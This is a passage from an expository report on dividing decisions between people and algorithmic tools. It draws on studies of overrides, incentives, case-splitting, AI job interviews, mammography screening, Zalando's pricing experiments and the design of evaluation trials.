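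The managers at the car-parts retailer described earlier had a similar problem with the owners of independent stores, whom they described as careful with cash and suspicious of the stocking model. According to FM magazine, managers overrode the model about as often for these stores as for the company's own, but their overrides reduced stock more often at the independent stores. If managers override 48 of every 100 recommendations for both kinds of store, about 3 of those 48 overrides reduce stock at a company store, compared with about 18 at an independent one. A report that only counted overrides would miss this difference.

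Better forecasts would not have removed the pressure on these managers, because the owners bore the cost of unsold parts. The researchers suggest selling on consignment, so that a store pays for a part only once a customer buys it. The owner would then have much less reason to object to the model's advice, and the manager would have less reason to give in to those objections.

### Giving people authority so that they keep working

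Taking decisions away from staff may improve the decisions but still leave the organisation worse off, because people who no longer decide have less reason to gather information. The economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans published a model of this tradeoff in 2020. Athey told Miller (2020) that a firm might sensibly leave a person in charge even when the AI decides better, because having authority motivates that person to pay attention.

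A simplified version uses three quantities. Let q be the chance that a hiring tool identifies a good candidate and e the chance that a recruiter does, which depends on her effort. Let v be the value to the firm of her choice compared with the tool's, which is below 1 because she partly pleases herself. Whoever is in charge uses the other's suggestion when they have none of their own. The firm then gets

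- e × v + (1 − e) × q with the recruiter in charge
- q + (1 − q) × e × v with the tool in charge.

If q is 0.8, v is 0.9 and the recruiter finds a good candidate 80% of the time whether she or the tool is in charge, the firm gets 0.88 with her in charge and 0.94 with the tool in charge. But with the tool in charge, her work matters only in the one case in five where the tool finds nobody. If she therefore stops trying and her success rate drops to 20%, the firm gets 0.84, which is less than the 0.88 it would get with her in charge.

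Improving the tool can also leave the firm worse off. Suppose the tool is in charge, q is 0.5 and the recruiter succeeds 60% of the time, which gives the firm 0.77. If q rises to 0.6 and she responds by making less effort, so that her success rate falls to 20%, the firm gets only 0.67. Further improvement eventually outweighs her lost effort, because a tool that is right 95% of the time gives the firm at least 0.95 even if she does nothing.

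Athey and her colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which motivates people by recommending things they don't want. A manager who prefers to hire people like himself can leave the work to a tool that has the same bias. If the tool is unbiased and he has the final say, he has to read the applications to make a case for his favourite. The firm gets more effort from him, but may also get more of the biased hiring it wanted to stop.

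Dell'Acqua tested how AI recommendations affect effort by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés. He randomly varied whether they received recommendations and how good these were. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés, accepted its choice more readily and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. This result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. However, the study covered only one task and two levels of AI quality, and if the model above is right, the result would reverse with a good enough tool.

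Time pressure can have the same effect as low motivation. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on American child protection agencies, uses national records from 2010 to 2023 to compare agencies before and after they adopted screening algorithms. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but the share that confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially. The paper attributes this to hurried staff accepting the recommendation and spending their time verifying it instead of analysing the case. By contrast, hotline workers in Allegheny County often disregarded faulty scores. The drop in confirmed cases could mean that agencies chose the wrong families to investigate, but because the same agencies decide what counts as confirmed, it could also mean that tired investigators missed more.

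The effort needed to act on a recommendation can also distort the recommendation itself. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia and colleagues, 2025) studies hotels whose managers receive price recommendations from an algorithm. Changing prices takes time and attention, so managers don't always do it. In the paper's model, this gives the algorithm's designers a reason to exaggerate. For example, if the best price for a room rises from €100 to €106 but the manager ignores any suggested change below €10, an honest recommendation leaves the price €6 too low. A recommendation of €110 gets the manager to act and leaves the price €4 too high. Exaggerating therefore improves both adherence and the price, but the hotel would do better still if the software set €106 directly. Garcia and colleagues estimate that hotels lose money from biased advice and could gain by automating.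 Managers who realise the recommendations are inflated also have good reason to trust them less.

### Paying for adherence or for good decisions

The simplest way to get staff to follow a tool is to reward them for following it. If the tool gets 90 of 100 cases right, a strong enough reward will produce 90 correct decisions. That is better than the 85 that staff might get right if they could override the tool freely, as the record of most of the bail judges suggests, but worse than the 95 that the best loan evaluators might get right. The reward would bring both groups to 90, and it would remove the overrides that could show the organisation which group its staff resemble.

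Paying for accuracy seems to work better than fixed pay where accuracy can be measured. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner and colleagues (2025) had almost 1,500 people estimate prices with an algorithm's help. Those paid for their own accuracy, or in a contest against others, worked harder and used the advice more effectively than those on fixed pay. Describing the algorithm as also drawing on human expertise made people use its advice more, especially those on fixed pay. This is an easy way to increase use of the advice, but it gives people no reason to check whether the advice is right.

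Feedback can help people who overrate themselves. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies and colleagues, 2024), participants acting as managers chose between making hiring decisions themselves and leaving them to an algorithm. Those who learned how well they had hired became more willing to use the algorithm, because managers had on average been overconfident. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. Unlike a campaign to promote the tool, the same feedback should also make people who outperform it more confident in overriding it.

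In both experiments, the right answers were known and came promptly. A bank waits months to learn whether a loan was good, so the details of its bonus scheme matter a great deal. A loan officer who loses pay when a borrower defaults but gains nothing when one repays does best by refusing everybody, while a commission on every loan makes it best for her to approve everybody. If she instead receives 1% of what each loan earns or loses, she gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 9 on a default. She then does best by approving loans whose chance of default is below 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, which is also the bank's cutoff.

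A 1% share may still be too small to make her look for information. Suppose an interview takes an hour of her time, which she values at 20, and raises the bank's profit by 30 on average. The bank wants her to do it, but her share of the benefit is only 0.30, so she will skip the interview and accept the tool's score. The bank could raise her share, but her income would then depend heavily on luck. It would probably do better to pay her for the interview and check that what she learned was used in the decision.

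## Which divisions of work between people and models perform best

Country managers at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, earned more when their shops brought in more revenue, so they had a financial reason to follow a pricing tool that had raised revenue in a trial. They often ignored it. Good incentives may not be enough if people see the wrong information or are assigned the wrong part of the job.

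### What the user sees

In 2008 Zara tested software that recommended prices for its end-of-season sales, and clearance revenue in the two pilot countries rose by 5.8%. Zara then introduced the tool country by country and let managers make the final decision. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in the winter sales of 2010, managers followed 61% of the tool's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in franchise countries. When managers departed from a recommendation, they usually set a lower price.

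The managers were following a habit from before the tool arrived, when a weekly report showed them how long each price group's stock would last at the current rate of sales. They cut the price if the stock would outlast the sales period, and usually aimed to sell at least 90% of it. They also liked to merge price groups, which left fewer prices to set because company rules prevented merged groups from splitting again.

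Clearing the stock can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 shirts left. At €20 it will sell 70 and take €1,400, while at €12 it will sell all 100 and take €1,200. The tool would recommend €20, but a manager watching the stock would see 30 unsold shirts and cut the price. Zara's managers behaved similarly. Each additional week the stock was likely to last raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point.

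In 2011 Zara began showing managers the measure its tool was designed to maximise, which was clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have fetched at full price. Adherence to the tool's recommendations hardly changed. In 2012 Zara added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points compared with countries where Zara owned the shops. A manager can judge a score of 45 more easily when she can see that she had reached 50 by the same point last year.

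The evidence for the second change is good but not conclusive. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so the comparison group had to be the countries where it runs its own stores, and managers there had helped to design the screen. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the tool least but fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern may be due to chance, since people with an unusually low figure in one season tend to move back towards the average in the next.

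Revenue improved over the same years, but other things changed too. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary from the business school where one of the researchers works, advises companies to show managers how each possible price would affect the figure they care about. Like the suggested dates in Peru or a list of the model's inputs, this kind of help costs little and doesn't reduce people's authority. It suits cases where the tool works better than the old habit and staff share the goal it was built for but can't see their progress towards that goal.

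### Limits on what people may change

An organisation can also allow people to make only small changes to a recommendation. In a 2018 follow-up to their work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustments were small.

In the earlier example, the shop manager's model doesn't account for festivals. His own forecasts miss by 10 sales a day, while the model's miss by an average of 4. If he agrees to use the model on condition that he can add 2 to each forecast, he misses by 2 on ordinary days and by 38 on the one day in ten with a festival, an average of 5.6. Allowing this small change is worthwhile if he would otherwise abandon the model, but it doesn't let him use what he knows about festivals, which require large changes on a few days.

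A cap on the number of overrides does the opposite, allowing large changes but only a few of them. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has K overrides to spend over T periods. In each period, a default rule gives a scarce resource to the neediest household, and she sees how much more good it would do elsewhere. If there are τ periods left, including this one, and she has k overrides, she should use one only if the gain is at least

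V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining periods. The expression is the value of carrying the override into the next period instead of spending it now.

Suppose she has one override to use over two days, and each day there is a 50% chance that the default is already the best choice. In one office, every useful override gains 10. In another, nine out of ten useful overrides gain 2 and the tenth gains 82, so the average is also 10. In both offices, saving the override for the second day gains 5 on average. In the first office, she should therefore take a gain of 10 as soon as one is available. In the second, she should use the override on the first day only if it gains 82. Her expected gain there is then 8.85, compared with 7.5 if she takes the first gain she sees.

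How often she should override depends on whether the gains are all similar or mostly small with a few huge ones. Multiplying all the gains by ten would make no difference, because it would also make waiting ten times as valuable. The researchers prove this for a broad class of distributions.

The researchers also examined records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers assigned households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. When places in transitional housing had recently come free, caseworkers were less likely to deny one to a household that would normally have got it. This fits the model, but also almost any account in which scarcity affects decisions. Caseworkers also departed from their usual pattern more on Mondays, perhaps only because harder cases had built up over the weekend. The caseworkers had no algorithm or formal cap, and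 the researchers inferred the "default" from the caseworkers' own habits, so the data can't show whether a cap would have improved anything.

The model assumes that the caseworker judges every gain correctly, so she would do at least as well with unlimited overrides as with a cap. A cap can help only if some overrides are mistakes. The loan evaluator described earlier made 30 overrides, which fixed an algorithm's 10 mistakes but added 20 new ones, leaving 80 of 100 decisions correct. If the lender let her make only 10 overrides and she kept the best ones, she would get all 100 right. If she could not tell which overrides were good and dropped 20 at random, she would get about 87 right, which is better than 80 but worse than the 90 she would get by never overriding. A cap therefore works well when people know which of their doubts are strongest, and badly when many overrides are justified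 at once, such as after a fault in the data.

#### Asking for a forecast and letting software place the order

Managers who know something useful about demand may still be bad at deciding how much to buy. Flicker (2025) developed a method that corrects a manager's forecast for bias and turns it into a range of likely sales. Software can then use that range to calculate the order. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the method outperformed both people's own orders and purely algorithmic ones in eight experiments, including some in which people's private information came from images or sounds.

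As a simplified example, suppose that when a manager forecasts sales of 120, actual sales follow a bell curve with an average of 110. They usually fall within 20 of that average (a standard deviation of 20). If each sale earns €3 and each unsold item loses €1, the shop should order enough to meet demand 75% of the time, which is about 123 items. If each sale earns €1 and each unsold item loses €3, the shop should order enough to meet demand only 25% of the time, which is about 97 items. A manager who ordered the amount he forecast would buy 120 in both cases.

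The method uses the manager's knowledge and leaves the calculations to software, much as the car-parts retailer did when its merchants adjusted forecasts instead of stock levels. It requires an explicit cost structure and a reasonable way to estimate the manager's bias. A buyer who makes two large purchases a year would take a long time to build up enough of a record to estimate that bias.

### Splitting the work by case

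Instead of having a person and a model work on every case together, an organisation can give some cases to each. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, explain when this is better. Let a be the model's accuracy on a type of case and h the person's. Let r be the share of her mistakes that correct advice would put right, and w the share of her correct answers that wrong advice would spoil. With advice, her accuracy is

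a × [h + r × (1 − h)] + (1 − a) × [h − w × h].

Suppose she gets 70% of cases right on her own, correct advice fixes 60% of her mistakes, and wrong advice spoils 30% of her correct answers. The best arrangement then depends on how good the model is at each type of case:

| Model's accuracy | Person alone | Person with the model's advice | Model alone | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 65% | 40% | Person alone |
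| 70% | 70% | 76% | 70% | Person with advice |
| 90% | 70% | 84% | 90% | Model alone |

Fügener and colleagues tested the idea on data from 2019, in which online workers sorted 100 images into ten categories, such as breeds of dog. The model got 77 right. They simulated several arrangements and compared them with having one person look at each image. Leaving everything to the model raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, giving people its advice on every image raised it by 11.7, and splitting the images raised it by 19.5. In the best split, the model handled the 64 images it was most certain about, one person with advice handled each of the next 16, and about four people without advice looked at each of the 20 hardest.

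Most of the gain (16.9 points) came from replacing people with the model on the images that were easy for it. Moving the freed people to harder images added 3.0 points, and giving people the model's advice on the middle group slightly reduced accuracy. An organisation that automates easy cases and then cuts staff would not get the 3.0-point gain.

Dividing cases between people and a model beats full automation only if the two have trouble with different cases. The split brought no improvement on images that both found hard or both found easy, or where the model was much better than people. These results come from simulations with an image model that is now very old, so the general pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

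*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) directly tested splitting decisions between people and software. People online judged whether statements were true, and GPT-4o, a leading language model in 2024, estimated the probability x that each statement was true. Software deciding alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers measured how often people were right after seeing each value of x, and automated the judgements on which software would do better. This left people only the statements that GPT-4o gave a 33% to 69% probability of being true.

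| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides the clear cases and people decide the rest without its advice | 74.7% |
| AI decides the clear cases and people decide the rest with its advice | 74.9% |

People were useful in cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain, but giving them the AI's advice in those cases made almost no difference. When the prediction was clear, they did worse than if they had copied it, because they were too confident in their own judgement. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one for which its prediction was uncertain.

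Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best division of work still left people some statements, though far fewer, and its advantage over full automation was negligible. Splitting work by case may therefore be temporary for tasks like this one, where people have no information that a better model can't also get.

#### Who decides which cases go where

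The model should usually determine which cases go to people. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* describes three earlier experiments on sorting images. The best results came when the AI passed people the images on which its confidence was low. People who could pass images to the AI did worse than the AI alone, even when they tried hard, because they often misjudged which images were difficult.

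But a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If Allegheny County had automatically closed every report with a low score, its hotline workers could not have caught the scores that faulty data had made too low. Splitting work by case is therefore safest when the model's confidence reliably reflects its accuracy and its high-confidence mistakes do little harm or are easy to reverse.

#### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

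When a model's confident mistakes could be fatal, an organisation can vary how much human attention each case gets while still having a person review every one. A Swedish trial did this with about 106,000 women who attended breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

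Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group with two radiologists, and the AI group had no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance.

The arrangement also cut reading work by 44% in the trial's interim results, according to the website ecancer. If two radiologists read each of 1,000 mammograms, they do 2,000 readings. If two read the riskiest 100 and one reads the other 900, they do 1,100, or 45% fewer.

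This trial provides some of the strongest evidence in the field because it was large and randomised and measured what happened to patients afterwards. But it changed the number of readers and gave them the software's marks at the same time, so its results can't separate the effects of the two changes. Radiologists still looked at every mammogram, so the result doesn't support having software alone read low-risk women's mammograms.

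### Splitting the work by stage

A model can instead do one step of every case. In the clearest example, an AI interviewed job applicants and human recruiters decided whom to hire. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a company that recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI followed the recruiters' interview guide and could ask follow-up questions. Recruiters then reviewed the interview and a separate test before deciding.

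*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, describes a company that received 70,884 applications. The main comparison covers the 53,660 assigned directly to either a recruiter or an AI. In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants received offers, compared with 8.70% in the recruiter group. Applicants in the AI group were also 17% more likely to get a job and stay in it for a month.

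According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about 60% of the company's recruiters had wrongly predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse.

The extra offers don't seem to be due only to leniency. Recruiters gave higher marks to people the AI had interviewed, and in the other group they were marking their own interviews, so they may have been more lenient with the AI group. But if they had only lowered their standards, the additional hires should have left sooner. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to be in the job a month later. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report that the people hired were no less productive.

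The researchers think the AI helped mainly because it was consistent. Its interviews covered more of the required topics and got more of the information recruiters needed, while still responding to each applicant. The company had 131 recruiters evaluating applicants, and differences in how they interviewed would have made applicants harder to compare. If this explanation is right, an employer with one excellent interviewer has less to gain from using the AI.

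Dividing the stages also has drawbacks. About 7% of the AI's interviews had technical problems, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. They may still save time overall. For example, a recruiter who used to spend 20 minutes on an interview and 5 reviewing it would now spend only 10 minutes, all on the review. But if she were too busy to review the interview properly, the second stage would add little.

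Among applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who chose a recruiter. An employer could therefore treat the choice as information about an applicant, as Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* discusses. Applicants who choose the AI because it is available late at night might not expect that choice to count against them.

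#### When the AI interview is an extra step

In the Philippines, the AI replaced an existing interview. *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI interview that came before any recruiter looked at the application. The researchers worked with a recruitment platform that filled junior technical jobs, and two of the four were affiliated with it.

In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed the interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting reports. Hiring managers then held the final interviews without knowing which recruiter had picked each candidate. They passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the reports and 29% of those chosen from résumés and résumé scores alone. The reports seem to have helped by letting recruiters check applicants' claims about their skills. In the second experiment, about one in five applicants who completed the interview had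 listed a required skill in which the AI found no ability. A human expert who checked a sample of interviews almost always agreed with the AI's ratings.

The second experiment made the interview part of normal hiring and found a similar gain of 20 points, though the estimate is imprecise enough that chance could explain it. Neither experiment followed the candidates into the job.

About 75% of the invited applicants never completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. Aka and colleagues found signs that those who finished were more serious about finding a new job, which might appeal to employers. But they also cite a study by Avery and colleagues (2026) in which an AI-scored interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, with the largest losses among women and the best-qualified applicants. An employer that compared only its finalists would not see these losses.

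Splitting work by stage is therefore most likely to work well where the step is repetitive and follows a guide, applicants already expect it, and a person with enough time uses the result. Jabarian likewise thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs.

#### When the person's stage is to deliver the result

A person at the last stage can also make a decision more acceptable without making it better. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) on financial advice from an AI. Involving a human adviser didn't change the quality of the advice, but it made customers more willing to take it, especially for riskier investments. Customers gained because the advice was good, but the same effect would do harm if the advice were bad, which is what critics of human oversight fear.

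### Time pressure

Busy people look for short cuts, and following an algorithm is only one of them. In an early version of a study published in 2025, Snyder and colleagues found that workers relied more on an algorithm's recommendations when their workload was higher. Franchise managers at Zara seemed to do the same, since each additional price group they managed made them about 1.5 percentage points less likely to override its recommendations. Managers of Zara's own shops became 2.6 points more likely to override them, apparently because they fell back on merging groups and clearing stock.

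Before giving a busy team a tool, a manager should find out how its members decide when they have no time to think. If their usual shortcut is worse than the tool, making the tool's recommendation the easiest option will probably help. If they have important information that the tool lacks, they need fewer cases so that they have time to use that information. Suppose a team member has 300 minutes for 100 cases. If the tool advises her on every case, she has 3 minutes for each, but if 64 are automated, she has more than 8 minutes for each of the other 36.

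### Fitting the arrangement to the user

The arrangement that works best on average may suit only some staff. Style of thinking mattered for the drug company's salespeople in the experiment by Krakowski and colleagues, described earlier, and experience can matter too. In a field experiment summarised in the same special issue, Zhang and Narayandas (2025) gave customer service agents at a meal delivery platform AI-suggested replies. Agents responded faster and customers' mood improved more, particularly with less experienced agents. The suggestions were useful when customers wanted to cancel but less so when they were escalating a complaint. The platform might therefore do best by offering them mainly to new agents and for routine requests.

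Tailoring the division of work to each person isn't always worth the effort. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues could predict from test questions and early answers which people would do better with the AI's help. But they estimated that setting a different split for each type of person would add little accuracy, because the common split was already close to the best one for most people. A common procedure is more likely to hinder salespeople, who choose how to approach each customer, than these participants, who all had the same simple task and goal.

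## How an organisation can learn whether its tool improves decisions

The Swedish breast screening trial and the recruitment experiment in the Philippines both measured the effect of AI by using it for some people and not for others. Relying on the model's accuracy instead is much easier, because its developer has usually measured it already.

### What accuracy leaves open

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people, and how its advice affects people's decisions. A tool can predict well but no better than the staff who already do the job. Even a tool that predicts better than they do may not change decisions, because staff may ignore its advice.

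Even judging how well a tool predicts is difficult. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a tool that predicts nobody will reoffend is more than 95% accurate but useless. AUC, the measure used earlier for the sepsis tool, avoids this problem but measures only how well a tool ranks people. Setting a cutoff also requires accurate probabilities, and few validation studies of criminal risk tools report whether theirs are accurate.

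A better prediction, like private information, is valuable only if it moves a case across the cutoff. A new model could improve thousands of scores without changing any loan decisions or earning the bank any money.

### A trial with three arms

The most informative test assigns each case at random to people alone, the model alone, or people who see the model's advice. Suppose a bank does this with loan applications and earns an average of 20 per application with people alone, 32 with the model alone and 28 with people who see the model's advice.

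| Comparison | Difference | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| People with the model, minus people alone | +8 | Whether giving staff the tool helped |
| Model alone, minus people alone | +12 | Whether the tool decides better than the staff |
| People with the model, minus model alone | −4 | Whether keeping staff in the decision adds anything |

A bank that made only the first comparison would correctly conclude that the tool is a success, but it would not discover that leaving the final decision to staff costs it 4 per application, before counting their time. If it made only the second, it would expect to gain 12 per application but gain only 8, and it would not know why.

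Averaging profit over all applications, including refused ones, also avoids much of the selective labels problem. Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, but the bank knows it earned nothing from her. Average profit is therefore comparable across the three arms, even though the bank lends to different people in each. A court could similarly count all the offences and all the days in jail in each arm.

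The third comparison sometimes shows almost no difference. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a study of investors who received an automated adviser's suggestions for rebalancing their portfolios. Leaving the final decision to the investors cost them very little compared with full automation.

#### When the model should not decide alone

Letting the model decide alone is unethical if people would probably catch serious mistakes that can't be undone, as at the child-welfare hotline. It can also be unlawful under rules such as Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. Michigan's automated fraud findings led to constitutional claims against the state.

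An organisation can sometimes estimate how well its tool would decide alone without running a trial in which it does so. In the court trial of the Public Safety Assessment, researchers randomised only whether the judge saw the tool's advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reports that Ben-Michael and colleagues still developed a way to compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool and the tool alone. Such estimates need more assumptions than a trial that tests the tool alone, because nobody sees what the tool's own decisions would have led to. An organisation can also let the tool decide alone only where mistakes do little harm, such as in setting the price of a pair of boots.

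### Zalando's test of its managers' overrides

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has an algorithm that sets a discount of up to 70% for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it. An override can only lower the price, and it applies the same discount in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the company secretly blocked overrides on randomly chosen groups of products. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

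The company began cautiously, experimenting only on the worse half of the proposed overrides. It ranked them using an existing prediction of how the profit margin would differ between the algorithm's price and the manager's. The worse half covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. Over 15 days, blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit on the products by 237%. The increase in profit was so large in percentage terms partly because the heavily discounted products had earned little to begin with.

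The second experiment blocked every override on the chosen products in eight countries for 13 days, whether or not the company expected it to do well. Among products with overrides, blocking them cut revenue by 38%. Profit fell by 13%, but that could easily be chance. The average concealed a large difference between good and bad overrides:

| Overrides, ranked by the company's prediction | Effect of blocking them on profit | Standard error |
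|---|---|---|
| Better half | −32% | 11 points |
| Worse half | +10.5% | 10 points |

Zalando could therefore keep the overrides it predicted would be good and block the rest. It didn't need to identify which managers overrode well, something researchers struggled to do with the bail judges.

The evidence for blocking the worse half is weaker than for keeping the better half. Both experiments tested roughly the same kind of low-ranked override, but the estimated gain fell from 237% to a statistically uncertain 10.5%. Huelden and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the smaller amount of data. Two weeks is also a short time in fashion. Some coats that went unsold at the higher price may have needed a bigger discount later, and neither experiment lasted long enough to measure that loss.

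Zalando's design avoided two common mistakes. The company randomised clusters of similar products rather than individual products, because a shopper who finds one pair of boots too expensive may buy a similar pair. If the two pairs had been in different groups, that switch would have exaggerated the difference between the groups. Zalando also compared each group with its own earlier results. Before the second experiment, the products whose overrides it was about to block were already earning about 22% less than the others, probably by chance. Comparing only the groups' later results would have put the loss from blocking at 30% instead of 13%.

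The managers did not know about the experiments, so they kept proposing overrides as usual. If Zalando blocked half of their proposals permanently, the managers would notice, and they might put less effort into the other half.

### Why experience may not teach users how good a tool is

Even a doctor who sees hundreds of a tool's recommendations a year may never manage to judge it without a trial. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) show mathematically why. She finds out whether a warning was right only if she acts on it, for example by ordering a biopsy. If she does nothing, she gets no result and her opinion of the tool stays the same.

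For example, suppose one in ten patients is ill and the doctor judges 85% of patients correctly. She doesn't know whether the tool is right for 90% of patients or 80%. It is in fact right for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, and she starts by following it. Out of 1,000 patients, the tool flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy. She biopsies all 180, and half of the biopsies find no illness.

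She updates her opinion after each biopsy:

- The better tool would flag 90% of ill patients and the worse one 80%, so finding disease multiplies the odds that she has the better tool by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125.
- The better tool would flag 10% of healthy patients and the worse one 20%, so a false alarm halves those odds.

When there are equal numbers of each, the false alarms easily outweigh the others. Long before the last biopsy, she concludes that her tool is the worse one and starts to overrule it.

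The evidence in the tool's favour is among the 820 patients it cleared. Of these, 810 were healthy, and each would have multiplied the odds that she had the better tool by 1.125. The other 10 were ill, and each would have halved those odds. If she had known the outcome for all 1,000 patients, she would have been practically certain that she had the better tool.

Once she stops trusting the tool, she orders biopsies based on her own suspicions. The tool would have cleared some of these patients, so she now sees its correct all-clears as well as its false alarms, and her trust recovers. Then she goes back to following it, sees only its alarms and stops trusting it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can continue forever when illness is rare enough (in this example, when fewer than about 40% of patients are ill). When illness is common (here, more than about 60%), a user may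 instead become convinced that a worse tool is better.

The result offers another explanation for what looks like algorithm aversion. *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a summary from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, notes that people may keep overruling a tool because their work never lets them learn its value. In the model, a user who wavers indefinitely must have the better tool, so a manager who took the wavering as a sign of a bad tool would be wrong. Real staff, however, may waver for many other reasons.

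The doctor in the model also overlooks the number of alarms. Among 1,000 patients, the better tool raises 180 and the worse one raises 260, so a hospital analyst who knows how common the illness is could tell them apart by counting. The hospital could also follow up a random 82 of the 820 patients cleared by the better tool, perhaps with a later scan instead of a biopsy, and count each of them ten times to represent all 820. Monedo, the online lender described earlier, did something similar when it approved applicants at random.

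### Why short pilots mislead

The effect an organisation measures in the first month of a trial may not last in the following years. In Kentucky, for example, a 2011 law made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, a study of more than a million criminal cases by the economist Megan Stevenson, found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail. But it increased releases before trial only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial also went up.

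The larger effect Albright found for the same law, described earlier, was on release without money bail. That measure includes defendants who would otherwise have paid bail and gone home, so it can rise even when no more defendants are released. An evaluation that measured only how judges set bail in the first few months would therefore have overstated the law's effect.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. They recommend measuring several effects separately. Suppose staff make the following share of decisions correctly, depending on their history with a tool:

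| Experience with the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Have it today for the first time | 78% |
| Have had it for a year | 73% |
| Had it for a year and lost it today | 66% |

The immediate effect is 78 − 70, or a gain of 8 points. The "habituation" effect is 73 − 78, or a loss of 5. Adding them gives the overall effect after a year:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 8 − 5 = 3 points.

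A one-week pilot would show an effect of about 8 points. The last row gives the "skilling" effect, 66 − 70, which means that a year of using the tool has made staff perform 4 points worse when they work without it. An organisation would want to know this before the software fails or the vendor raises its price.

A short pilot can also make a tool look less useful than it is. If staff find the tool confusing at first, managers may reject it even though it would have helped within a few months. When this is likely, managers should train staff on practice cases before starting the trial.

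Many trials randomise each case, so the same person has the tool for some decisions and not for others. Using the tool can change how people decide without it, so their unaided decisions are a poor guide to how they would have done if the tool had never been introduced. If having the tool for half their cases changes people as much as having it for all of them, the trial above would compare 73% with 66% after a year, and the measured benefit would be 7 points when the true benefit was 3.

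Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising people instead and staggering the dates on which their access to the tool changes. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it partway through. A trial with five periods needs at least ten people, one for each possible schedule, and would need many more for precise answers. They suggest that a simpler trial, in which each person either always or never has the tool, may be better when there are few staff. Their method also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout, which is unrealistic for products that vendors update every few weeks.

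A tool's benefit can fade because staff have started to accept everything it recommends, or because they have stopped reading its recommendations. Both lower the share of correct decisions, but staff follow the recommendations more often in the first case and less often in the second. To tell which has happened, the organisation needs a record of what staff did with each recommendation.

### What to record when people override

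Many organisations record an override only as an exception, with a reason chosen from a menu. That isn't enough to tell whether the override was a good idea. A useful log covers every case, including those where the person agreed with the tool, and records:

- the score, the recommendation, the cutoff and the version of the model at the time
- whether the person saw the recommendation, and whether they had already made a judgement of their own
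- the final decision, who made it and how many cases they had that day
- for an override, the particular fact that the person thought the tool had missed
- the outcome and its date, or a note that the decision itself prevented anyone from seeing it.

Wang and Baiocchi point out that software can keep recording recommendations while hiding them from staff. The organisation then knows what the tool would have advised in the cases staff decided without it.

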